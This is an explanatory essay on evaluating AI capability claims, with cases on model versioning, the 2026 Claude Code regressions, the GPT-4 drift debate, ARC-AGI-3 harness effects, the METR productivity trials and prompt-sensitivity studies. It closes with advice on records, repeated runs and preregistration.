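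Scientific discovery will be harder to judge. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Five outside experts accepted it in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, November 2026), but said OpenAI hadn't properly credited the human work behind it. Marcus and Brundage didn't specify whether a mathematical proof counts as a scientific discovery, or how much earlier human work "little or no human involvement" allows, so the panel will have to decide.

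### Betting on the economy instead

Some people avoid these difficulties by betting on economic statistics. According to Kling's *AI and the Economy*, the writer Freddie deBoer offered Alexander a bet that the economy will stay roughly normal until February 2029, and chose economic measures to avoid "fuzzy terms like AGI". Critics complained that one of his thresholds, 18% unemployment, was so high that he couldn't lose. DeBoer replied that unemployment had reached 15% only a few years earlier for reasons unrelated to AI, so with a lower threshold he might lose because of some other catastrophe.

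*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) has more careful wording. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and one other person. MacAskill's side wins if US output per person, adjusted for inflation, grows by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033, measured from its previous peak. Measuring from the peak prevents a mere recovery from counting. If output fell from 100 to 80 and then recovered to 92, it would have grown by 15% without making anybody richer than before the fall.

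Official statistics will probably settle that bet with little argument, but they measure capability only indirectly. Growth could stay below 15% because the models can't do the work, or because laws, electricity shortages or cautious managers prevent them from doing it.

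## Fixing which model and which product is tested

Barnett's bet with Caplan deliberately leaves the choice of AI open. Most capability claims name a product, such as ChatGPT or Claude Code, and the company that sells it can change part of it without changing the name. Two people who try "the same" chatbot a month apart may get different results because, without knowing it, they used different systems.

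### What a product name covers

| Layer | What it does | A change that users could easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Determine how likely each next word is, given the text so far | The company moves the same model name to a newer version |
| Serving software | Runs the weights on the company's computers and picks the words | A faster method of calculation rounds numbers differently |
| Reasoning effort | Sets how much working the model does before it answers | The company lowers the default |
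| System prompt | Gives the company's own instructions, ahead of the user's | A new line requests shorter answers |
| Memory | Controls how much of the earlier conversation and working the model receives at each step | The software drops old material sooner |
| Tools | Let the model search, run code or pass work to other models | A cheaper model takes over some subtasks |

People who use an app control few of these layers. Programmers control more when they use the API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send text straight to the model. They can write the system prompt, supply the tools and usually set the effort.

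Even an API name may not identify the weights. Some names refer to one fixed version, called a snapshot, and often include its date. Others are labels that the company can move to a newer version at any time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under one such label, two months apart. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

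### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reads and edits a user's files and runs commands. In March 2026 users began to complain that it had become less intelligent. The complaints went on for about six weeks, until Anthropic traced them to three separate changes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives the dates and causes.

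On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because at high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. A message in the product explained the change, and users could switch back to high effort, but most kept the new default. Anthropic restored the high default on April 7.

The second change introduced a bug. Claude Code normally sends the model its earlier reasoning along with the conversation, so that the model has a record of why it made each edit. On March 26, Anthropic released an update meant to clear this reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. Because of the bug, the software cleared it again at every later step. The model had less and less information about its plans as it worked, and users noticed repetition and odd tool choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

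On April 16, Anthropic changed the system prompt to limit responses to 25 words between tool calls, and to 100 words in a final answer unless the task needed more. It had found no harm in several weeks of internal testing. When Anthropic later ran a wider set of tests, one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and the new Opus 4.7, and the company removed the limit on April 20.

| Dates in 2026 | Who was affected |
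|---|---|
| March 4–25 | Users who kept the default effort |
| March 26 – April 6 | Those users, and anybody who resumed a session after an hour |
| April 7–9 | Only people who resumed a session after an hour |
| April 10–15 | Nobody |
| April 16–20 | Users whose version included the length limit |

A programmer who always set the effort to high and never left a session idle would have noticed no decline until April 16, while a colleague with the same subscription could have had poor results for a month. Both could have tested Claude Code carefully and reached opposite conclusions. The claim that "Claude has got worse" was true of the product but not of the underlying model, since the API was unaffected throughout.

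Anthropic's tests and its staff's everyday use did not reproduce the complaints at first. Some staff were using builds that differed from the public one, and two unrelated internal changes hid the bug. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that some users felt "gaslit" by the company's first response. The company had good evidence that its API was sound, but a test that rarely triggers a fault is poor evidence that customers aren't encountering it.

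### What a user could have proved at the time

The most thorough outside evidence came from Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. According to InfoQ, the audit showed that Claude had shifted from researching first to editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. The session files are much better evidence than an impression, because they were written at the time and anyone with access can repeat the counts. They show that the product behaved differently on Laurenzo's work, but they can't show which layer had changed or, by themselves, rule out that the work had changed too.

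Controlled comparisons could have answered the first question. In mid-March, a user could have run ten tasks at the default effort and again at high effort, and a clear difference would have exposed the first change. Running the same tasks through the API, with the same model and effort, would have shown whether the fault was in Claude Code or in the underlying model or API. The memory bug would have been harder to find because it appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour. Ten fresh sessions would all have looked normal, and only someone who already suspected the idle time would have tested for it. One person is also unlikely to make enough runs to tell the 3% drop from the length limit apart from chance.

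No user could have proved why Anthropic made the changes. One commenter on Hacker News suspected that the company had cleared old reasoning to save money and that speed was a "convenient excuse". Transcripts can't show whether that was true, but they did help to identify the faults. Anthropic said it was able to find them because people sent in feedback through the product or posted specific, reproducible examples.

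### Was GPT-4 getting worse in 2023?

A similar argument three years earlier shows how much depends on what "worse" means. In the spring of 2023, many users of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, felt that it had declined. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) tested this on two snapshots, from March and June, that OpenAI offered side by side. One task was to think step by step and say whether a number was prime. In the paper's revised version, which used 500 primes and 500 composite numbers, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. Its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about 4, because the June version did not follow the instruction to think step by step and usually just answered "No". Over the same months, the older and cheaper GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6% to 76.2%.

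The paper's first version tested only primes, so the right answer was always yes. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version called nearly every number prime, while the June version called nearly every number composite. Neither version was really checking. In one answer, the March version listed every possible divisor of 19,997, then said none of them worked without dividing by any. If a model switches from guessing "prime" to guessing "composite", its accuracy on a test made up only of primes will appear to collapse.

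Chen and colleagues' revised test appears to answer this objection, since half of its numbers are composite and the drop is still there. But they drew those numbers at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two-thirds of the composites in that range end in an even digit or a 5. A program that looked only at the last digit, and called every other number prime, would get all the primes and two-thirds of the composites:

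$$0.5 \times 100\% + 0.5 \times 67\% \approx 84\%$$

The shortcut's score matches the March version's 84%. A score of 84% is therefore no evidence of any deeper skill, though the match doesn't prove that GPT-4 used the shortcut. Narayanan and Kapoor had guarded against the shortcut by leaving out every number with a factor below 30.

Another of Chen and colleagues' tasks gives better evidence about what had changed. A number is "happy" if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually produces 1. When asked to count the happy numbers in a short range and to work step by step, GPT-4 scored 83.6% in March and 35.2% in June. Without the request for steps, the March version scored 27.0% and the June version 32.0%. So the June version was slightly better when neither was asked to show its working. It did worse on the main test because it no longer wrote out the steps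 when told to.

This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and behaviour. A model gets its capabilities mostly from pre-training, the long and expensive first stage that companies don't repeat for an existing model. Companies then adjust its behaviour through fine-tuning, a cheaper kind of training that they do regularly and that can bring out or suppress an ability. To show that GPT-4 had lost an ability, somebody would have had to try many ways of getting the June version to write out its steps, and fail. Nobody had done that, so Narayanan and Kapoor were right that the paper didn't demonstrate a loss of capability.

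Narayanan and Kapoor granted that the users also had a point, since someone whose prompts have stopped working gets little comfort from hearing that other prompts would work. In the paper's programming test, for example, the June version of GPT-4 had begun to put extra text around its code, and Chen and colleagues counted an answer as a success only if it ran unedited. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that this did not measure whether the code was correct. That is a good objection to the claim that GPT-4 had become a worse programmer, but a company's software would still have broken if it ran GPT-4's answers unedited.

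The programmer Simon Willison thought that people were probably just noticing more of GPT-4's flaws as the novelty wore off, but he also suggested that the lack of release notes "may be the biggest story here" (Willison, 2023). The paper didn't confirm users' suspicions in 2023, but in 2026 Anthropic confirmed similar suspicions about a different product, for reasons that had nothing to do with the weights. "You've just got used to it" is therefore a guess that needs checking each time against results from before the alleged decline.

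### One model with scores of 70% and 100%

The harness can matter more than any of the changes so far. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. A score of 100% means finishing every level in no more moves than a typical person needs on a first attempt. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on one setup and 70.3% on another. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) lists these scores alongside those of its rivals.

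The two setups differ in what the model receives at each move. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, calls the first a provider adapter. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when a game runs long. The standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface. A model carries forward only the notes it writes, so it loses some of what the Claude Code bug also removed.

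OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) criticizes the standard harness as it stood in July. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had to work out each game afresh at every move because the harness discarded its reasoning. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. Fixing both problems raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI argues that testers should use the settings that customers get in its products.

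ARC Prize replied, in effect, by publishing both scores. Its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness at maximum reasoning effort. With the adapter, it scored 99.9% at high effort and 96.7% with effort set to "none". So for this model on these games, changing the harness raised the score more than raising the effort to its maximum.

Each score supports a different claim. The 100% supports the claim that GPT-6.2 Astra, with features that OpenAI offers to any developer, can learn these unfamiliar games as efficiently as people do, and it refutes the claim that no language model could. The 70.3% is the score to use when comparing companies' models, because it was measured under equal conditions. On the same standard harness, Astra came second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 81.2%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8%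 there and 97.5% with an adapter, a bigger gap than Astra's. The standard harness evidently holds some models back more than others, so the ranking might change if every company used its own software.

People can easily make the mistake of comparing scores from different setups. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, many compared its 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the benchmark's non-public games. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 99.9% came from the adapter and the 7.8% from the standard harness, though TNW had made the same comparison in its own launch coverage. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol's 7.8%.

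TNW's headline goes a little far, though, because the adapter contains no knowledge of the games and no strategy for playing them. It mainly gives the model back its own earlier thoughts. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness called Schema that contributes far more. Schema makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens, and plan with it. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its weights unchanged, scored 95.35% on the public games this way, although it also got a second try at any game where it scored below 80. This result shows what Sol can do when people have supplied a good method, but it is not evidence that Sol finds the method for itself.

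### "That was an old model"

Sometimes both sides agree on which system a study tested, but the defender replies that the system is out of date. People often say this about a trial by the evaluation group METR. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced programmers to work on 246 real tasks in projects they had known for five years on average. For each task, a random draw decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

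The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers were allowed to use AI.

One participant, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, accepted that AI might have slowed the work down at the time, but thought that citing the result three months later would be a mistake because newer models could do far more with less guidance. This rescue is acceptable because it leads to a prediction that, if the participant is right about newer models, the same trial with newer tools should come out differently.

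METR repeated the study starting in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that the original developers now took 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, the estimate was 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Posts soon presented this as proof of an 18% productivity gain. Bowley (2026) corrected this misreading in *METR's developer productivity research*. The 18% estimate comes from ten people, and the data are compatible with no gain.

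METR calls the new data "only very weak evidence" for the size of any speedup, because AI had become too popular for the experiment to work well. Some developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also reduced participation. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One reported avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Leaving out such tasks lowers the average measured speedup, so METR thinks the true speedup is probably bigger than its estimate. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

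*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a separate analysis of the same data, starts from an overall speedup of 6% and gets about 20% under assumptions that deliberately favour AI. The difference gives some idea of how much the missing tasks and people could have affected the result, but it doesn't show how much they did.

So "that was an old model" is a valid reply to somebody who claims in late 2026 that AI slows experienced programmers down and cites only the first trial. It doesn't refute the original finding, which was about early-2025 tools used by people who knew their projects well, and it doesn't show that today's tools save time. METR thinks they probably do, but bases this largely on conversations with developers, and developers in the first trial misjudged the effect by 39 percentage points. Better evidence will need a different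 study design. One option METR is considering is to give everybody fixed tasks, so that nobody could hold back the ones where AI helps most.

### What to write down

Most of these arguments would have been shorter if somebody had kept a proper record. For a test of Claude Code in April 2026, it might have looked like this:

> We tested Claude Code version 2.1.101 with Opus 4.6 on 12 April 2026 between 14:00 and 16:00 UTC, with effort manually set to high. We used the standard system prompt with no added instructions and kept web search off. We started a new session for each task, never left it idle for more than five minutes, and allowed one attempt per task. We saved the full transcripts and the grading program.

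The line about idle time would have seemed pointless on the day. Testers can't know in advance which details will matter, so they should record whatever takes little effort to note. If an app doesn't show its version, the date, time and subscription type will at least let the company look it up later. Testers using an API should specify a snapshot by name if there is one.

The testing software, or harness, belongs in the record too. *Benchmark, Agent, and Tool-Use Harnesses for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, counts the scoring program and the websites or databases an agent works with as part of the harness. Any of these can change between two tests of an unchanged model. Published scores can also change, so a dated copy is worth saving. TNW reported that five figures in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra changed after the launch. One of them, the model's hallucination rate (how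 often it makes things up), went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%.

A record shows only the changes the company has disclosed. To notice the others, a tester has to run a fixed set of questions with known answers at the start, before anybody complains. The tester should run the set twice on the first day, because some answers will differ even when nothing has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* notes that Chen and colleagues found disagreement rates of 2.8% and 7.0% for single versions. By comparison, 67.6% of GPT-4's answers about happy numbers changed between March and June 2023, far too many to put down to chance.

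Running the check questions through both the app and the API helps locate a change. If the app's answers get worse and the API's don't, the weights are probably the same and the fault is in the product. The questions should also resemble real use. Short puzzles would not have caught the Claude Code bug, but a long task left idle over lunch might have.

### When a claim should expire

The best verified score on ARC-AGI-3's non-public games with the standard harness rose from 0.51% in March 2026 to 7.78% in July, according to Zeng and colleagues. By September it was 62.7%. The statement "frontier models score below 10% on ARC-AGI-3" was correct in July but badly wrong about six weeks later.

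A claim about "frontier models" or "AI" should therefore have an expiry date, and in late 2026 three months is a sensible default. A claim about a named product should expire sooner if the company announces a new version or the product starts answering the check questions differently. Enthusiasts' claims should expire too. A demonstration that Claude Code handled a long task on March 3 was poor evidence that it would do so on March 27.

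An expired claim is untested rather than false. An older model's failure doesn't settle what a newer model can do, so whoever wants to use the claim, defender or sceptic, has to run the test again. A defender who answers every failure by pointing to the next release should name the version on which they would accept a failure.

A claim about one fixed version with fixed settings doesn't need an expiry date. "GPT-4's June 2023 snapshot answered 51.1% of these questions correctly with this prompt" will be as true in ten years as it is now.

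### After a company withdraws a model

Companies retire old model versions, and then nobody outside the company can run them. In 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor complained that OpenAI maintained its snapshots for only a few months. Later conclusions about a retired model depend on what people saved while it was available.

Anyone with complete transcripts can check the grading, look for hints from a human, and count the successes. Chen and colleagues released all their prompts and responses, so a reader could confirm that the numbers tested in the paper's first version were all prime and that the March version of the model skipped the divisions, even if the model were no longer running. Some outputs, such as proofs, can be checked on their own.

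Once a model version is withdrawn, nobody can test an explanation that requires new runs. If a critic suggests that the June 2023 version would have written out its steps with a firmer instruction, the saved answers can't settle the question, because no one gave the model that instruction. The evidence for a claim that the model could never do something is then limited to what testers tried while it was available. Testing a newer version doesn't solve the problem. If it succeeds, that doesn't show that the old version could have, and if it fails on an old task, the cause may be a change in behaviour like the one in GPT-4.

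Open-weight models avoid most of this trouble, since anyone who has kept the files and the software that runs them can repeat the test. Researchers can test a rival explanation for a closed model's result only until the model is retired, so two people who disagree about it should agree on the extra runs and make them before then. Otherwise, they may only be able to conclude that the model failed under the conditions tried, without ever learning whether it would have passed under others.

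## Testing more than one wording of the question

Two people can test the same version of a model with the same settings and still get different results because they worded the question differently. Jo's car wash scores depended heavily on the prompt, but some of those prompts added facts or a method, which arguably made the task easier. Prompt sensitivity is a stranger problem, in which the result changes even though the task stays the same and the tester may have changed only the layout, the order of the answer options, the names in a story or the phrasing of the request.

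When results depend on a prompt's wording, an enthusiast can try prompts until one works and post that one, and a sceptic can stop at the first that fails. Neither has to lie, and they may not notice that they are selecting for the answer they want, since rewriting a prompt that gave the "wrong" result feels like correcting a mistake.

### Counting mangoes

In *Can We Count on LLMs?*, Ball, Chen and Herley (2024) gave GPT-4 lists that mixed two words at random, such as "mango" and "peach", and asked how many times "mango" appeared. They put the question before the list in one prompt and after it in the other, and ran each prompt 500 times at each list length, with a new list every time. On 20-item lists, GPT-4 was right 48.2% of the time with the question first and 76.2% with the list first. When they kept the question first but changed the words to "airedale" and "aspidistra", accuracy fell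 to 29.6%.

So one person could report that GPT-4 usually counts a short list correctly, another that it usually fails, and both would have 500 runs to show for it. The ordinary margin of error doesn't warn them. For a share $q$ of correct answers in $N$ runs, the 95% margin is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{N}}$$

or about 4.4 percentage points for the 48.2%. The formula allows for luck in which lists came up, but it takes for granted that the wording and the choice of fruit make no difference.

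Ball and colleagues call this mistake the fixed-effect fallacy. A tester gets a result for one prompt and one set of inputs and wrongly extends it to the whole task. The name comes from statistics, where a fixed effect is roughly one that stays the same across all the cases a claim covers, and a random effect is one that varies between them. The psychologist Herbert Clark described the fallacy in 1973 with a thought experiment. Suppose people are equally good at spelling nouns and verbs. One experimenter picks a few of each, tests many people, and finds that they do better on the nouns. Another picks different words and finds the reverse. Both results can be statistically significant, and testing more people won't help, because the difference comes from the particular words chosen.

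A tester also can't rely on common sense to tell which changes are harmless. When Ball and colleagues attached a person's name to each number in an 11-item list, GPT-4's accuracy at sorting fell from 95% to 52%, but its accuracy at finding the median rose from 68% to 90%. GPT-4 multiplied a two-digit number by a four-digit one correctly 69% of the time with the numbers in one order and 80% of the time in the other.

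These tasks are unusually hard for language models, and the prompts didn't ask GPT-4 to work step by step, so the figures are a poor guide to what current models can do. But the fallacy doesn't depend on the model. Ball and colleagues argue that anybody who treats the wording as irrelevant should have to show that it is, which seems right when checking takes a few minutes.

### Colons and capital letters

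In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts. They varied capitalization, spacing, the punctuation after labels such as "Passage", and whether the options had letters or Roman numerals. For each of 53 tasks, they drew ten formats at random and measured the spread in accuracy between the best and worst formats.

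The median spread was 7.5 percentage points. The largest was 76 points, on one task with LLaMA-2-13B, an open-weight model from Meta, but the median is a better guide to what a tester should have expected. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the median was 6.4 points. Larger models and more worked examples in the prompt didn't remove the problem. It also affected comparisons between models. When either the 13-billion or the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 won by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the other would win by at least two points in a different format.

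The main objection is that Sclar and colleagues' grading could fail a model that would have given the right answer in its own words. They mostly checked which of the permitted answers the model rated as most probable, and sometimes whether its text began with exactly the expected answer. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested this objection on seven models, six benchmarks and twelve prompt templates. On a set of school science questions graded by probability, Google's Gemma-2 scored between 25% and 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model instead read each written answer and decided whether it matched the correct one, the standard deviation fell to half a point. Human graders largely agreed with that model's decisions.

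Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is mostly a fault of the grading. They didn't rerun Sclar and colleagues' 53 tasks, so we don't know how much of the 7.5 points would disappear with different grading, but their result gives good reason to distrust large spreads from rigid graders. Jo's keyword grader had the opposite effect and hid a real difference between prompts. The mango results are harder to attribute to grading, because GPT-4 really was miscounting. Its average count on the 20-item lists was 10.04, when the true average was 10.57.

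Hua and colleagues' data also show a limit to their conclusion. Human graders checked a sample of answers under all twelve templates, and only 73% of the questions got the same verdict every time. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the figure was 52%. The averages held steady because answers that went from right to wrong roughly balanced those that went the other way. Stable averages are enough for ranking models, but rephrasing a single question may still turn a right answer into a wrong one.

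Strict grading is also sometimes correct, such as when a company's software has to run a model's code unedited. Whoever makes the claim then has to state that the format is part of the task.

### New names and numbers in school mathematics

A better-known paper that sceptics cite is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by researchers at Apple. The researchers turned 100 word problems from GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school mathematics, into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times, producing 5,000 new problems that required the same steps as the originals. They reasoned that a model that had learned the method should do about as well on the new versions.

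Most of the 25 models did worse. Gemma2-9b fell from 87.0% to 79.1%, though GPT-4o barely changed, from 95.0% to 94.9%. Changing only the names lowered scores less than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues also tested problems with an irrelevant remark added. One problem asks how many kiwis Oliver has picked and mentions that five were "a bit smaller than average". Some models subtracted the five. GPT-4o's score fell to 63.1% on these problems, and even o1-preview, then OpenAI's strongest reasoning model, scored only 77.4%. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models imitate solutions from their training data and can't reason logically.

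Critics have challenged nearly every step. Mirzadeh and colleagues were struck by how much scores varied between the 50 sets of new problems, but ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* points out that sets of 100 questions vary by chance. A model with a 79% chance on every question would have a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{100 \times 0.79 \times 0.21} \approx 4.1$$

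correct answers per set. Gemma2-9b's was 3.0, so its variation needs no special explanation.

The same article found that the new problems could be harder. The paper's example template comes from a problem about 62 toys, but it draws the new total from between 100 and 500, so it can't reproduce the original. Larger numbers lead to more arithmetic mistakes, which are different from not knowing what to add.

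Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the open-weight models, using a method that accounts for some templates being harder than others. Only eight models showed a statistically significant change. The new problems also had larger numbers overall, and after the researchers adjusted for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight. Microsoft's phi-2 stopped doing worse on the new versions when it could write a short program to do the arithmetic. But for Gemma2-9b and a mathematics model called Mathstral, they found no better explanation than patterns learned from the training data.

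In an appendix to a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the drops aren't statistically significant under the critics' assumptions, which they don't accept. They also doubt that extensive significance testing would add much to the paper. The critics have the better case here, because anyone who argues from falling scores that models can't reason has to show that the scores really fell. Still, with only 100 original problems, a real drop of a few points could easily fail to reach significance. The evidence supports the claim that some small models from 2024 relied partly on familiar problems much better than it supports the claim that language models can't reason.

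The irrelevant remarks caused the biggest drops, and a later test on newer models shows why testers need to check their variations. Apple never released its problems containing these remarks, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) uses a new set of 945, for which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the remarks. GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 all lost accuracy on them. But many of the remarks weren't clearly irrelevant. One problem gave the weight of some bags and added that "last season the same bags used to contain 8 kgs each", which a careful reader might take as a correction. GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the 945 remarks truly irrelevant, and on those the models lost between 0 and 2 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

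That is a serious but inconclusive objection to the original finding. A second AI judge kept 36% of the remarks where GPT-5.5 kept 12%, so the judges disagree about what counts as irrelevant, although the drop was indistinguishable from zero with either judge. An AI judge might also throw out the very remarks that confuse AI models. Giving the problems to people would be a better check. If people also subtract the small kiwis, the remark has changed the question, but if they ignore it, the sceptic's test is fair.

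### Does the problem persist in newer models?

On some tasks, the wording of the prompt now makes almost no difference. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested eight models on 1,037 questions from the American law school entrance exam. The models answered with no added instructions, with an instruction to act as an "expert", or in a fixed answer format. None of the eight models' scores differed significantly between these conditions. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, the data were good enough to show that the scores were within two percentage points of each other, which is a stronger finding than a failure to detect a difference.

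These models were getting 97% to 99% of the questions right, though, so they had little room to improve and few borderline questions to get wrong. The test also varied only the instructions around the questions, not the questions themselves. A review, *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), concludes that later models depend less on carefully chosen examples, but that their behaviour can still change with the phrasing, the requested output format, the available tools and how a conversation divides the task into turns.

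"The prompt was bad" is therefore a weak excuse when GPT-5 fails an LSAT question, but it can be a good excuse for a failure on the car wash question. Testers have to check whether it holds for each task.

### 2,430 versions of one experiment

Wording is only one of the choices a tester makes, and each further choice multiplies the number of possible combinations. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) illustrates this with a simulation about anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate. Psychologists measure anchoring with an index that is 0 if the number has no effect and positive if it pulls estimates towards itself. Humans typically score between 0.3 and 0.6.

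Vaccaro tested for the effect in language models using every combination of the following choices:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Model | 9 |
| Instructions (human-like persona, incentive, none) | 3 |
| Distance of the irrelevant number | 3 |
| Way of presenting the number | 3 |
| Estimation question | 5 |
| Treatment of extreme answers (keep or drop) | 2 |

That makes 9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 experiments, each of which a researcher could defend. The index ranged from strongly negative, meaning that estimates moved away from the number, to above 1.0, a stronger effect than people usually show. A researcher could choose three models from different companies and report "consistent evidence" of human-like anchoring, while another could choose three that showed none.

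The range reflects more than prompt sensitivity, because the 2,430 versions also differ in the model, the question and the treatment of the data. With a range that wide, some of the results at each end will also be flukes. Vaccaro presents it as an illustration and takes no position on whether language models really show anchoring. But the range does show that a result from one version, or from a few that the researcher picked afterwards, is very weak evidence about the rest.

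The remedy is to write down before the test every variation and how the results will be combined, and then to report every result. Vaccaro includes this in a template for registering studies in advance, but two people arguing online can do it in a shared document.

### Choosing the wordings

Both sides should write some of the wordings. If an enthusiast and a sceptic contribute five each, neither can later complain that the other picked the only prompt that works or the only one that fails. Twelve wordings may be plenty for measuring an average, since Hua and colleagues found that twelve templates gave nearly the same results as more than a hundred on the one benchmark where they compared them.

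Until testing starts, each side may object to the other's wordings, but only if a wording changes the right answer, leaves out something necessary or gives away part of the solution. *AlienBench* (2026), which tests originality by having models imagine a creature, is an example of careful wording. It has five alternatives to its main prompt, written by hand, that swap "imagine" for "picture" and "creature" for "organism". They avoid "extraterrestrial", which would have made strangeness part of the request, and "animal", which would have narrowed the choice.

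If the disputed claim covers a whole kind of task, the names and numbers in the questions should also vary, within a range both sides have agreed on. A few people who don't know what the dispute is about should then try a sample of the questions to confirm that the right answers are clear. The grader should accept a correct answer in any form, unless the form is part of the claim.

### Which score goes with which claim

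Suppose an enthusiast and a sceptic disagree about whether a model can find a time when five colleagues are all free. They write three wordings each and try every wording on the same 100 sets of calendars. These scores are invented:

| Wording | Written by | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Calendars first, then the request | Enthusiast | 92 |
| Request first, then the calendars | Enthusiast | 88 |
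| Calendars in a table | Enthusiast | 84 |
| Calendars in full sentences | Sceptic | 81 |
| Times on a 12-hour clock | Sceptic | 70 |
| Everything in a forwarded email chain | Sceptic | 41 |

Three different headlines would be true. The best score supports "AI can schedule meetings, with 92% accuracy", the average supports "AI gets three meetings in four right", and the worst supports "AI gets most meetings wrong when the request comes by email". If the enthusiast and the sceptic had tested separately, the enthusiast would have reported an average of 88% and the sceptic 64%.

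The score from the best wording suits a claim that the model *can* do the task, since a model that fails on a clumsy prompt may still be able to do it. But the top score out of six is probably partly luck, so the enthusiast should run the winning wording again on new calendars and report that result. The average score suits a claim about what the model *usually* does. For a claim that people can *rely on* the model, the worst wording matters most, because users won't know which phrasing to avoid. A stricter test of reliability is to count the calendars that the model got right under all six wordings, which can't be more than 41 here.

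Testing more wordings can raise the best score and lower the worst, but never the reverse. Someone free to keep adding wordings can therefore push either score in the direction that suits them, so the number of wordings has to be fixed beforehand. Some of the differences in the table would also appear if the two people ran a single wording several times, so they need repeated runs before they attribute a gap as small as the one between 92 and 88 to the phrasing.

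The average can also mislead, because it counts every wording equally, while real users use some wordings more often than others. If nine in ten of an office's requests arrive as forwarded emails and the rest are spread evenly over the other wordings, the model will get about 45% of that office's meetings right, rather than the 76% average.

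## Repeating the runs and stating the uncertainty

Repeated runs show how much a score moves when nothing has changed. Until people know that, they can't attribute a gap like the one between 92 and 88 to the prompt, the model or a recent update.

### Why an unchanged prompt gives different answers

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. Raising a setting called temperature makes the less probable tokens more likely to be drawn. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token, so every run should be identical.

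Repeated runs of the same prompt can produce different outputs even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) reports 1,000 runs of an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, on the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at that setting. The runs produced 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 runs continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

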